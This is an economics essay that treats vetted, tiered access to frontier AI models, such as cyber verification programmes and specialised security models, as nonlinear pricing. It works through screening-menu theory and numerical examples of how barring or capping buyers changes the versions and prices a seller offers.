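# Tiered access to frontier AI models as nonlinear pricing: does limiting who may buy change what is offered?

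## Price tiers, permission tiers and limits on who may buy

Under tiered access, a developer sells several versions of an AI model, some to anyone who pays and others only to customers it has vetted. Developers vet customers because the skill that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a program also helps an intruder exploit it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, both reserve their strongest cybersecurity capabilities for vetted customers. Economists study tiered offers as nonlinear pricing. A seller who cannot see what each buyer would pay offers a menu of versions, each with its own price, and buyers sort themselves by what they choose. The standard theory lets every buyer pick anything on the menu, but governments, cloud companies and the developers themselves now close parts of it to some buyers. It is not obvious how those limits affect the rest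 of the menu.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Customers use them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. API customers mostly pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million tokens the customer sends to that model, and a higher price for tokens the model writes. Because every request passes through machines the seller controls, the seller can treat customers differently. For example, a safety classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for hazardous subjects, can block a question from one customer and allow the same question from another. Developers of open-weight models don't have this control, because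 they publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

### Price tiers

A price tier is a version or usage level that anyone may buy. Model classes are the clearest example. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current class, and $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra. The rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* are $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol and $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Output tokens therefore cost eighty times as much in the top class as in the bottom one.

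OpenAI also sets different prices for a single model according to speed. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 40% less than the standard rate for eligible background work that can wait up to eight hours, and the model's lowest listed rate is half the standard one. The "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The model's output therefore currently sells for $20 to $120 per million tokens, depending on the level of service.

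Subscription plans differ in how much use they allow and in which models customers can choose. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model for technical fields that Anthropic offers to the general public, comes with the company's paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the two larger individual plans, Max and Ultra, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and its restricted counterpart Mythos combined, after which they must buy credits or switch to another model. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, users of the Free and Go plans get Terra in the company's work and coding tools, while subscribers to Plus and higher plans can choose between Terra and Luna.

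Competition affects these tiers unevenly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most powerful of the three. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Those models are an outside option, something a buyer can get without this seller, and in July they seem to have mattered most at the low end of the menu. Prices at the top later fell too, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra did.

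### Permission tiers

A permission tier is a version open only to buyers whom the seller or a government has approved, however much a buyer would pay. OpenAI tells applicants in the terms of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access."

Such tiers exist because the public versions refuse a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's generally available models carry safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced the company's present scheme. The scheme dates from 6 October 2026 and has three tiers, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants. Defense Access lets people who protect systems analyse malware, respond to incidents and check whether a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attack, such as penetration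 testing (breaking into a system with its owner's consent) and writing exploits (code that makes use of a flaw). Specialized Access covers the same kind of testing on power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, along with research into the most severe techniques. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. An organisation's approved team can have up to 75 people for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access.

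OpenAI divides customers in a similar way. Customers without approval get standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, and individuals may apply for it. Daybreak Red, which is only for organisations, also reduces refusals on the newest general models and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security research. Customers need both Red and a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November 2026. The table lists these tiers alongside the price tiers as of late 2026.

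| Kind of tier | Offer | What the buyer gets | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | OpenAI: Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra | Four classes of model with standard safeguards, at $0.50 to $40 per million output tokens | Anyone who pays |
| Price | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | The top public model for technical work; many cyber and biology questions go to weaker models | Anyone on a paid plan or the API |
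| Permission | Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability checks | Organisations and individuals; no default seat limit for organisations |
| Permission | Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations; up to 75 people |
| Permission | Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques | Organisations; up to 25 people |
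| Permission | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models; standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 | Organisations and individuals |
| Permission | OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6.2; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organisations |
| Permission | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | The newest model trained for security research | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |

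Anthropic includes its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier and varies what they will do, so an independent bug hunter with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI varies both the model and what it will do. A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards and needs Red approval to avoid them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026 when the programme had three levels under other names, gives an example of how the levels differ. When a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in a web framework, the default GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model writes the exploit for a customer with trusted access. If the customer then asks it to run the exploit against a live target, the trusted-access version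 declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the request.

How much more a higher tier permits depends heavily on the task. For the August launch of Blue and Red, OpenAI measured how often its models would comply with requests for exploit chains, ways to bypass a login and similar advanced work, not how well they did the work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% for the same model with Blue access, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue access therefore barely differs from standard access on this test. But the test covers offensive work and Blue is meant for defensive work, so the results provide little evidence of what a Blue customer gains in ordinary use.

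These buyers may mostly be getting a model that refuses less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. The evidence of extra skill is stronger for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI finds it better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, though the outside laboratory Irregular judged the two broadly comparable except on long multistep work (Riley 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). The simplest economic models of a menu rank all versions on a single scale of quality. Astra and Luna can be ranked this way, since Astra is better at nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol are harder to rank, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is much better for a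 penetration tester but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, for someone who wants a thorough bug report.

Approved customers still have to pay. Anthropic's programme excludes the Free plan, and an organisation that wants Red Team or Specialized Access must be on the Enterprise plan or the API. Models that require approval are not all priced the same way. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI built it on. GPT-6 Rosalind, a life-sciences model that also requires approval, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. Some approved customers may pay very little, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. A seller that only wanted to find the customers able to pay the most would not give away credits for its top tier.

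Both companies also restrict how customers can pass the service on to others. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell it or build it into products for others, and Anthropic requires a separate approval before a customer may use its tiers to serve clients. Any seller that charges different prices needs some barrier to resale, because buyers who pay the lower price could otherwise supply everyone else. Here the restrictions also protect the vetting, since resale could give access to people the companies haven't vetted.

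All this developed in well under a year. OpenAI released its first model of the kind, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software, and Google gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* called the common strategy "selective access", a way to control the most dangerous capabilities and still make money from them. Before Anthropic had a formal programme, organisations spent two months lobbying it for Mythos. Customers willing to pay the asking price could not get access, which would not happen if price alone decided who could buy.

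### Limits set before the menu

An upstream limit on who may buy is one already in place when the seller designs its menu. The seller takes the limit as given and chooses versions and prices for the buyers who remain.

Governments have the strongest power to limit who may buy, because they can back it with law. The United States used export controls in June 2026 to restrict sales of Mythos 5, and it now takes part in Anthropic's review of every application for Specialized Access. A government can also impose a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires sellers to establish a customer's identity, and sometimes purpose, before a sale.

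Cloud resellers can narrow the market without meaning to. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies buy models from several developers, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic's programme requires that review by default, so on Bedrock it is open only to organisations with an exemption from the rules on data retention. OpenAI's approved tiers on Bedrock run on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber, a generation behind. A company that buys all its computing there therefore has fewer options, even though no rule targets Bedrock's customers. A chip maker or data-centre owner could also limit who buys, by making the vetting of end customers a condition of its contract with the developer.

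The developer's own safety policy is a harder case. When Anthropic decides that individuals may not have Red Team Access, the people who set its prices have to work within that decision, much as they would with a law. But the company can change the policy if it costs too much revenue or a rival drops a similar one. The policy is therefore an outside constraint only for the people setting prices, and evidence from voluntary limits applies to legal ones with some caution.

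Limits also differ in what they leave the excluded buyer. Under a full bar, that buyer may purchase nothing from the seller. A sanctions law that forbids all dealings with firms in a listed country would be one. Under a capability cap, buyers without verification may purchase only versions up to a set level of capability. Anthropic's rule for unsuccessful applicants works as a cap, since they keep the generally available models and any lower tier for which they qualify. A KYC rule can do either, depending on what the seller may offer to people who fail the check or decline to take it. (The seat limits of 75 and 25 are something else again, because they ration use within an organisation that has already passed.)

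For pricing, a full bar on a buyer should be distinguished from a cap on the capability it may buy, though newspaper accounts tend to call both "restricted access". Suppose a penetration-testing firm would willingly pay for the best version. A full bar removes the firm from the market, so the seller no longer has to consider whether such a firm, offered both versions, would choose the ordinary one to save money. A capability cap limits the firm to the ordinary version, which it may well value more than existing customers do. This adds demand for that version, unless the firm leaves for a rival or an open-weight model. There is therefore no reason to expect the seller to respond to both restrictions in the same way.

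A limit on who may buy could change the quality or price of the versions offered to the remaining buyers, and it could change whether a top tier exists at all. It can do one without the other, because the design of a version depends on who is left to choose it, while its existence depends on whether those few buyers cover the cost of providing it. That cost varies a good deal. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so once Anthropic has trained the public version, the restricted one needs little beyond different safeguards and staff to vet applicants. GPT-6 Cyber needed its own training, and only approved customers can pay for that training.

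## How a seller designs a menu when it cannot see what buyers would pay

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gives the standard account of a screening menu. In it, a single seller can make a product at any level of quality and posts one price for each level, the same for every buyer. Buyers differ in how much they would pay for extra quality. The seller knows the distribution of these valuations but not any individual buyer's valuation. A developer that posts prices for a low-end, a mid-range and a top model is roughly in this position.

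A buyer of valuation type θ who pays p for a version of quality q gets a surplus of θq − p. Each buyer takes at most one version. A version of quality q costs the seller c(q) per customer, and c is convex, so each further step up in quality costs more than the last. If the seller priced every version at cost, each buyer would choose the quality at which the marginal cost, c′(q), equals θ, the buyer's value for an extra unit of quality. This quality is efficient, meaning it maximizes the total gain from the sale, θq − c(q).

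### The temptation to step down

Suppose there are two buyers, with θ = 0.6 and θ = 1, and quality q costs q²/2 to produce. (Mussa and Rosen make this argument with a diagram; the numbers are added here for illustration.) Marginal cost is then q, so the efficient qualities are 0.6 and 1. A seller who could recognise the buyers would charge each of them the full value of their version, which is 0.36 for the lower one and 1 for the upper. This fails with posted prices because the keen buyer (θ = 1) can choose either version. That buyer would gain nothing by paying 1 for the upper version, but would gain 0.24 by paying 0.36 for the lower version, which they value at 0.6.

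The seller can keep the keen buyer on the top version by cutting its price to 0.76. The 0.24 it gives up is an information rent, the surplus a seller must leave to buyers who value the product highly so that they do not choose a cheaper version. The seller's profit is 0.18 on the lower version and 0.26 on the top one, or 0.44 in total.

The seller can earn more by making the lower version worse. The first small cut in quality loses almost no profit on that version, because at the efficient quality the last bit of quality costs about as much to provide as the buyer pays for it. Each unit of quality removed lowers the version's price by 0.6 but lowers its value to the keen buyer by 1. The keen buyer would therefore gain 0.4 less by choosing it, so the seller can raise the top price by 0.4. The seller stops at a quality of 0.2, where a further cut would lose as much on the lower version as it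 would gain on the top one. The two versions sell for 0.12 and 0.92, and profit is 0.52.

How far the seller reduces the lower version's quality depends on the ratio of keen buyers to others. Once there are three keen buyers for every two others, the seller earns most by dropping the lower version altogether. The top version keeps its efficient quality of 1 whatever the ratio. No one values quality more than its buyers do, so improving it cannot draw anyone away from a more expensive version.

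*Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) extends the argument to any number of buyer types. In the seller's best menu, each type is indifferent between its own version and the next one down. No buyer prefers a higher version, because the premium for it is set for someone who values quality more.

### Virtual value

For a whole market, let F(θ) be the share of buyers with a valuation below θ, and let f(θ) be the density of buyers at θ. The seller chooses a quality q(θ) and a price p(θ) for each type, under two constraints:

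- Participation: θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ 0, because any buyer can walk away.
- Incentive: θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ θq(t) − p(t) for every other type t, because any buyer can take a version meant for someone else.

The incentive constraint means that quality can never fall as θ rises, since a buyer who cares more about quality will not pick less of it. It also fixes the rents. Consider a buyer whose valuation exceeds θ by a tiny amount dθ. That buyer could take the version meant for θ and get q(θ)·dθ more out of it than type θ does, so the seller has to leave at least that much extra surplus. Adding up these amounts from the lowest type served, θ*, who gets no surplus, gives the information rent of type θ:

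U(θ) = ∫ q(s) ds, taken from θ* to θ.

The price equals the buyer's value for the version minus the buyer's rent, p(θ) = θq(θ) − U(θ). That rent depends on the quality of the versions sold to all buyers with a lower θ.

Now suppose the seller improves the version sold to buyers around θ by one small unit of quality. Those buyers number f(θ), and each pays θ more. But 1 − F(θ) buyers have higher valuations, and to stop them stepping down the seller must cut the price for every one of them by one unit. Revenue changes by θf(θ) − (1 − F(θ)). Dividing by f(θ) gives the gain per buyer served:

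φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

Mussa and Rosen call this marginal revenue, and later economists call it the virtual value. It is the buyer's valuation minus the rent that serving that buyer forces the seller to leave to buyers with higher valuations. The seller raises each type's quality until marginal cost catches up with it:

c′(q(θ)) = φ(θ).

Types whose virtual value is below the cost of the very first unit of quality get no version at all.

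At the highest valuation in the market, 1 − F(θ) is zero, so φ(θ) = θ and the quality is efficient. The quality of the top version therefore depends only on the highest valuation and the cost of quality, while its price depends on every version beneath it. Buyers with lower valuations get less than the efficient quality. Mussa and Rosen show that the top buyer still loses more surplus than any other, compared with a market where competition holds prices to cost.

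The rule needs a correction where φ falls as θ rises, because it would give buyers with higher θ a worse version, which they would refuse. φ can fall where the density of buyers drops steeply, since few buyers at θ would pay for an improvement while those above them would still need a price cut. In that region, the seller offers one version to a range of types, which economists call bunching, and sets its quality so that their average virtual value equals its marginal cost. Bunching never includes the highest type.

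Maskin and Riley give a distribution for which bunching, or selling the same version to buyers with different valuations, is necessary: F(θ) = θ(7 − 9θ + 4θ²)/2. Seven-eighths of buyers have valuations below 0.5. As valuation increases, virtual value rises to about 0.27, falls to about 0.21 and then rises again. If we combine this distribution with a cost of q²/2, which neither paper does, every buyer with a valuation between 0.5 and 0.75 gets the same version, with quality 0.25. A developer with many casual users and a few professional ones might face a market like this, and would then have reason to bunch customers with quite different valuations.

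### A worked menu

Suppose that valuations θ are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and that c(q) = q²/2. This menu follows from a more general uniform case that Mussa and Rosen solve. The profit and surplus figures are further calculations that are not in their paper.

With a uniform distribution, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so φ(θ) = 2θ − 1. Marginal cost is q. The rule gives q(θ) = 2θ − 1 for buyers with θ of at least 1/2, and the lower half of the market buys nothing. The rent of a buyer who is served is (θ − 1/2)², which leaves a price of θ² − 1/4. Substituting θ = (q + 1)/2 turns this into the tariff that customers would see:

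p(q) = q/2 + q²/4.

The top version has quality 1 and sells for 0.75.

| Valuation θ | Efficient quality | Quality on the menu | Price | Cost to the seller | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | none | – | – | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
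| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The seller excludes the buyer with θ = 0.4 because a unit of quality sold to that buyer would bring in 0.4 but lose the seller 0.6 in lower prices to buyers with higher θ. Production cost is not the reason, since the first small amount of quality costs almost nothing to make. Among the buyers it does serve, the seller offers a wider range of quality than competition would. At prices equal to cost, these buyers would choose qualities between 0.5 and 1, while under the seller's menu their choices range from 0 to 1.

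If every buyer got the efficient quality, the total gain would be 1/6 per potential buyer. Under the menu it is 1/8, of which the seller keeps 1/12 and buyers keep 1/24. A seller who could see valuations would take the full 1/6, so not seeing them halves its profit. The best single version, with a quality of 2/3 and a price of 4/9, earns 2/27, so offering the full menu instead raises profit by only 12.5%.

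### Quantities and discounts

Developers charge mostly by the token, so the quantity a customer buys matters as well as the version. In Maskin and Riley's model, q is the number of units bought, and each unit costs the seller the same amount c. Designing a menu of quantities is mathematically the same problem as designing a menu of qualities, because quality can be measured by what it costs to make.

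Let P be the price a buyer pays for the last unit purchased. In Maskin and Riley's constant-elasticity example, where a buyer with a higher θ has a proportionally higher demand price for every unit, their condition for the best schedule implies

(P − c)/P = (1 − F(θ))/(θf(θ)).

The left side is the markup as a share of the price. With uniform valuations the right side is (1 − θ)/θ, so the markup on the last unit is two-thirds for a buyer with θ = 0.6, one-third at 0.75 and zero at 1. The largest customer gets the last unit at cost and every other buyer pays more than cost for their last unit, so the seller always gives quantity discounts at the upper end of the schedule. Maskin and Riley show that, under some regularity conditions on demand, the average price per unit falls along the whole schedule if the hazard rate f(θ)/(1 − F(θ)), which compares the number of buyers at θ with the number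 above, does not fall as θ rises. For a uniform distribution, the hazard rate rises.

Whether a menu looks like a discount or a premium depends on the unit. In the worked menu, the price per unit of quality rises from 0.55 for the buyer with θ = 0.6 to 0.75 for the top buyer, which is a premium on quality. If a version's cost measures the computing it uses, the price per unit of computing falls from 5.5 to 1.5 for the same two buyers, which is a bulk discount. The eightyfold gap between OpenAI's prices for Luna and Astra output therefore doesn't show that Astra has the higher markup, because markup also depends on what each class costs to run.

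Maskin and Riley also find that the payment schedule becomes steeper throughout if the hazard rate falls at every valuation, so that there are always more buyers with higher valuations relative to those just below them. A general rise in valuations does not guarantee this. In their counterexample with three types, some buyers move from the lowest type to the middle one. The seller then has more reason to serve the middle type well, but a better middle offer is more tempting to the top type, so the seller has to lower the top price.

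### Many tasks and one budget

Mussa and Rosen's buyers care about a single thing, while a customer of a language model may use it for thousands of tasks and value each differently. Economists have found it very hard to work out prices for such buyers, and Maskin and Riley warned that even two hidden characteristics would make the problem difficult. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin show in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2026) that the problem reduces to one dimension under certain conditions. The first version of the paper, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), contains a full derivation.

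In the 2025 version, a buyer has a continuum of tasks and places weight wᵢ on accuracy in task i. Accuracy depends on the input tokens x and output tokens y spent on the task, and on fine-tuning z, which is extra training on the buyer's own data that helps with all tasks. In the paper's leading case, accuracy is xᵅyᵝ(b + z)ᵞ, where b is the model's quality before fine-tuning. The exponents add up to less than one, so returns diminish.

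Suppose the buyer purchases totals of X, Y and Z and may spread the input and output tokens over tasks at will. The best plan gives more tokens to the tasks with larger weights. If the buyer follows it, the total payoff is θQ, where Q = XᵅYᵝ(b + Z)ᵞ depends only on the totals and

θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β).

A single number, θ, now summarizes the buyer's whole profile of weights. When α and β both equal 1/4, θ is the square root of the average squred weight. For example, a hypothetical generalist who puts a weight of 0.4 on every task has θ = 0.4. So does a specialist who puts a weight of 0.8 on a quarter of tasks and zero on the rest. The specialist's average weight is only half as large, but the specialist makes up the difference by concentrating tokens on the tasks it values.

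The payoff θQ has the same form as in Mussa and Rosen, and the least cost of producing Q, written C(Q), is convex. The seller therefore sets C′(Q) = φ(θ), as before. It sells budgets of tokens, and customers with the same θ buy the same budget, however they use it.

The seller does best to keep relative token prices in line with relative costs and take its margin on the budget as a whole. All buyers turn tokens into accuracy in the same way, so skewing the mix towards input or output tokens would raise costs without helping to tell buyers apart. In the 2025 version, the seller charges an upfront fee plus a price per token of θ/φ(θ) times cost. In later conference slides, Bergemann and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, in which the customer pays a fixed sum for a budget to spend on tokens priced at marginal cost. The 2026 paper calls these committed-spend contracts. If Q replaces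 quality in the worked menu, the buyer with θ = 0.75 pays 0.3125 for tokens that cost the seller 0.125, and the top buyer pays 0.75 for tokens that cost 0.5.

Budgets are the best possible contract only if the seller could learn nothing from a buyer's θ about which tasks that buyer values more than others. Otherwise the seller may gain from setting terms task by task. In one example in the 2025 version, buyers differ in how many tasks they have and how much each is worth, and a seller restricted to budgets earns about 10% less than one that can control how customers divide their tokens among tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI do control some tasks through permission tiers, which depend on what the customer wants done, such as writing exploits, and not just on how many tokens it takes.

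### How well real price lists match

Bergemann and colleagues match the token budgets, minimum- and maximum-spend plans, multiple models and flat API prices in their analysis to products sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and the software-development platform GitHub. Prices in late 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's larger individual plans sell a weekly allowance that customers divide among models as they like, which is close to a token budget. The rule that customers may spend only half of it on Fable and Mythos fits less well. If use of each model were charged against the allowance at its true cost, Anthropic would have no reason to care how customers spent it. The rule makes more sense if computing capacity for the largest models is scarce.

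The ratio between output and input token prices fits better. If all tokens carry the same markup and the ratio of their underlying costs is constant, output should cost the same multiple of input at every level of the menu. The 2025 version noted a constant ratio in OpenAI's January 2025 prices. In late 2026, all four of OpenAI's classes, from Luna to Astra, charge five times as much for output as for input. This is weak support, since a seller that preferred round multiples would produce the same pattern.

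Flat API prices are harder to reconcile with Maskin and Riley, because a customer who buys a billion tokens at list price pays the same rate as one who buys a thousand. Large customers may negotiate lower rates privately. Anthropic's pricing documentation for customers who buy through Amazon's cloud mentions applying "any negotiated discount" to the standard rates. There may also be a good reason to charge a flat price.

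*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models buyers who differ in the value of each task, the number of tasks and their impatience. In the model, the cost of service is proportional to the number of tasks, and a customer's volume gives the seller no information about the value of each task. Each task is then like a separate sale to a buyer with the same hidden valuation, so the best price per task is the same at any volume. In Maskin and Riley's model, by contrast, a larger purchase is a sign of a higher valuation. If volume partly reflects scale and partly reflects a higher valuation, one might expect a flat list price with negotiated discounts.

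The same paper also explains tiers based on speed. Impatient customers choose fast, expensive hardware and patient ones choose the economy tier. Within each tier, the seller uses Mussa and Rosen's rule to separate customers by how much they value the service. McDougall and Sankaralingam tested this with simulations based on the measured performance of two generations of Nvidia chips. Customers sorted themselves as the theory requires in 83% of 105 configurations. Two tiers earned 26–66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large share of a request's value. These profits are simulated, but OpenAI's service levels for GPT-6.2 Astra, which range from discounted background work to Ultrafast, have the same structure.

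### Assumptions that fit model access badly

The assumptions of hidden valuations and posted prices fit an AI developer's self-service customers reasonably well, but they are less accurate for large firms that negotiate or vetted customers who have told the seller what they want the model for. The theory also assumes that the seller knows the distribution F. A developer with usage records from millions of accounts may know demand for its existing models fairly well, but it can only guess at demand for a capability that nobody has yet been able to buy.

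In theory the menu is continuous, with a version for every type of buyer, but OpenAI sells four main classes. Mussa and Rosen point out that a fixed cost for each version would reduce the menu to a few separate versions. *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination* (Jing and Radner, 2004) shows that gaps can also appear without fixed costs, when a product's unit cost is not convex in quality. Fixed costs matter a great deal for frontier models, which are expensive to train, but the worked menu counts only the cost of serving each customer. A lower version also does not always save the seller money. Fable, for example, is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards.

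Resale is a problem mainly for quantity discounts. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the seller charges everyone the same price for the same version, so a buyer gains nothing by reselling it. A bulk discount is harder to maintain because, as Maskin and Riley note, customers can pool their orders or buy through an intermediary.

The single scale of quality also fits specialised cybersecurity models poorly. Mussa and Rosen expected their results to hold with several dimensions of quality if buyers who care more about one also care more about the others. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how buyers' tastes are correlated. The basic model also has only one seller, although Bergemann and colleagues add open-source rivals. It assumes that a sale affects only the buyer and the seller, but selling an AI model that can write working exploits may harm people who have no part in the sale.

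Finally, the theory relies on price alone to separate buyers. Anthropic lists the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 when a request reuses stored input. According to CloudZero, which tracks cloud spending, the two models have the same prices throughout, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If anyone could buy either model, everyone who wanted the answers that Fable withholds would choose Mythos, so only Anthropic's vetting separates these customers.

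## What the menu becomes when buyers are barred or capped

Barring some buyers entirely makes the seller's best version worse only if those buyers are the ones who value quality most. In that case, the remaining buyers get better versions than before. A capability cap imposed on buyers regardless of how much they value quality changes even less. Prices stay the same, and the capped buyers take the best version still open to them. These results apply when the seller offers many versions and has no fixed costs, and when buyers differ only in how much they value quality and harm nobody outside the sale.

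In the two-buyer market of the previous section, the seller sold a quality of 0.2 for 0.12 to the buyer with θ = 0.6, and a quality of 1 for 0.92 to the keen buyer with θ = 1. If a law bars the keen buyer, the seller no longer has a reason to degrade the lower version, and sells a quality of 0.6 for 0.36. If the law bars the other buyer instead, the keen buyer gets the same version as before, but the seller raises its price to 1 because there is no cheaper version to switch to. If there were many buyers of each kind, barring half of each would not change the menu.

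### Pass rates and the hazard rate

When buyers' valuations vary continuously, barring some buyers changes the menu by changing the inverse hazard rate, (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), which is the gap between a buyer's valuation θ and virtual value. The formula below and the numerical results in this section are derived here, not taken from a paper.

Let r(θ) be the pass rate, the share of buyers with valuation θ who may still buy, and let R(θ) be the average pass rate among all buyers with higher valuations. Of the 1 − F(θ) buyers above θ, a fraction R(θ) remains. Of the f(θ) buyers at θ, a fraction r(θ) remains. The virtual value becomes

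φ(θ) = θ − [R(θ)/r(θ)] × (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

The bar's effect on the version offered to the buyer at θ depends only on the ratio R/r. That version improves if the ratio is below one, meaning the bar removes a larger share of the buyers above θ than of those at θ, and gets worse if the ratio is above one.

The table applies this to the running example, in which valuations are uniform between 0 and 1 and a quality of q costs q²/2. Profit is per buyer in the original market, so it reflects lost customers as well as changed prices.

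| Limit | Who buys | Version for θ = 0.7 | Top version | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | θ from 0.5 | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75 | 0.083 |
| Bar above 0.8 | θ from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 at 0.33 | 0.8 at 0.48 | 0.043 |
| Bar below 0.7 | θ from 0.7 | 0.4 at 0.28 | 1 at 0.79 | 0.078 |
| Bar on a random half | θ from 0.5, if admitted | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75 | 0.042 |
| Pass rate of θ | θ from 0.577, if admitted | 0.336 at 0.214 | 1 at 0.775 | 0.069 |
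| Pass rate of 1 − θ | θ from 0.333, if admitted | 0.55 at 0.284 | 1 at 0.667 | 0.019 |
| Cap of 0.6 on a random half | θ from 0.5 | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75, verified buyers only | 0.081 |

### Barring the highest valuations

Suppose a law bars everyone with a valuation above 0.8, a fifth of the market. To improve the version sold at θ, the seller must cut the price for all buyers with higher valuations, and the ban shrinks that group from 1 − θ to 0.8 − θ. This raises the hazard rate at every remaining valuation, and the virtual value rises from 2θ − 1 to 2θ − 0.8. Existing buyers who aren't barred therefore each get 0.2 more quality.

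The buyer with θ = 0.8 moves from a quality of 0.6 at a price of 0.39 to a quality of 0.8 at 0.48. That buyer pays more, but their surplus rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Buyers with valuations between 0.4 and 0.5, whom the seller used to turn away, now get a version too. Any quality also becomes cheaper. The price of a quality of 0.6, for example, falls from 0.39 to 0.33.

The seller drops every version above 0.8 because no remaining buyer would pay what the extra quality costs to make. This follows from Mussa and Rosen's solution for uniform valuations, in which quality depends on the highest valuation in the market but not on the lowest.

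The bar costs the seller 49% of its profit, and would have cost 57% if the seller had kept its old menu. The surplus of the remaining buyers more than doubles, from 0.009 to 0.021 per buyer in the original market. But the barred buyers lose 0.033, so buyers as a whole are worse off.

Only a uniform distribution produces the same gain of 0.2 at every valuation. In general, barring the buyers with the highest valuations raises the virtual value at θ by the share of buyers barred, divided by the density of buyers at θ, so the gain is largest where buyers are sparse. A market for AI models may look more like an exponential distribution, with many low valuations and a thin tail of high ones. A full exponential distribution has the same inverse hazard rate at every valuation. When the distribution is cut off at the top, the rate is lower throughout and falls to zero at the cut-off. *Third-Degree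 Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (2019) contains the formula for this case.

If buyers' θ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25, barring everyone above 1 removes only 1.8% of them. With the same cost of quality, the bar raises quality from 0.65 to 0.82 for the buyer at θ = 0.9, but only from 0.15 to 0.17 for the buyer at θ = 0.4. Such a bar would mainly benefit customers just below the cutoff, not the mass of ordinary users.

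### Barring lower valuations

If the law bars everyone below 0.7, the number of buyers at each remaining θ and the number above it stay the same, so neither the hazard rate nor any version changes. The price of every version rises by 0.04.

That amount was the information rent of the buyer at θ = 0.7. Once buyers below 0.7 are barred, the seller withdraws the cheaper versions and charges the buyer at 0.7 the full value of that buyer's version, 0.28. The difference in gains between each higher buyer and the buyer one step below must stay the same, so all the remaining prices rise by the same amount. Barring buyers with valuations below 0.5 would change nothing, because the seller was not selling to them.

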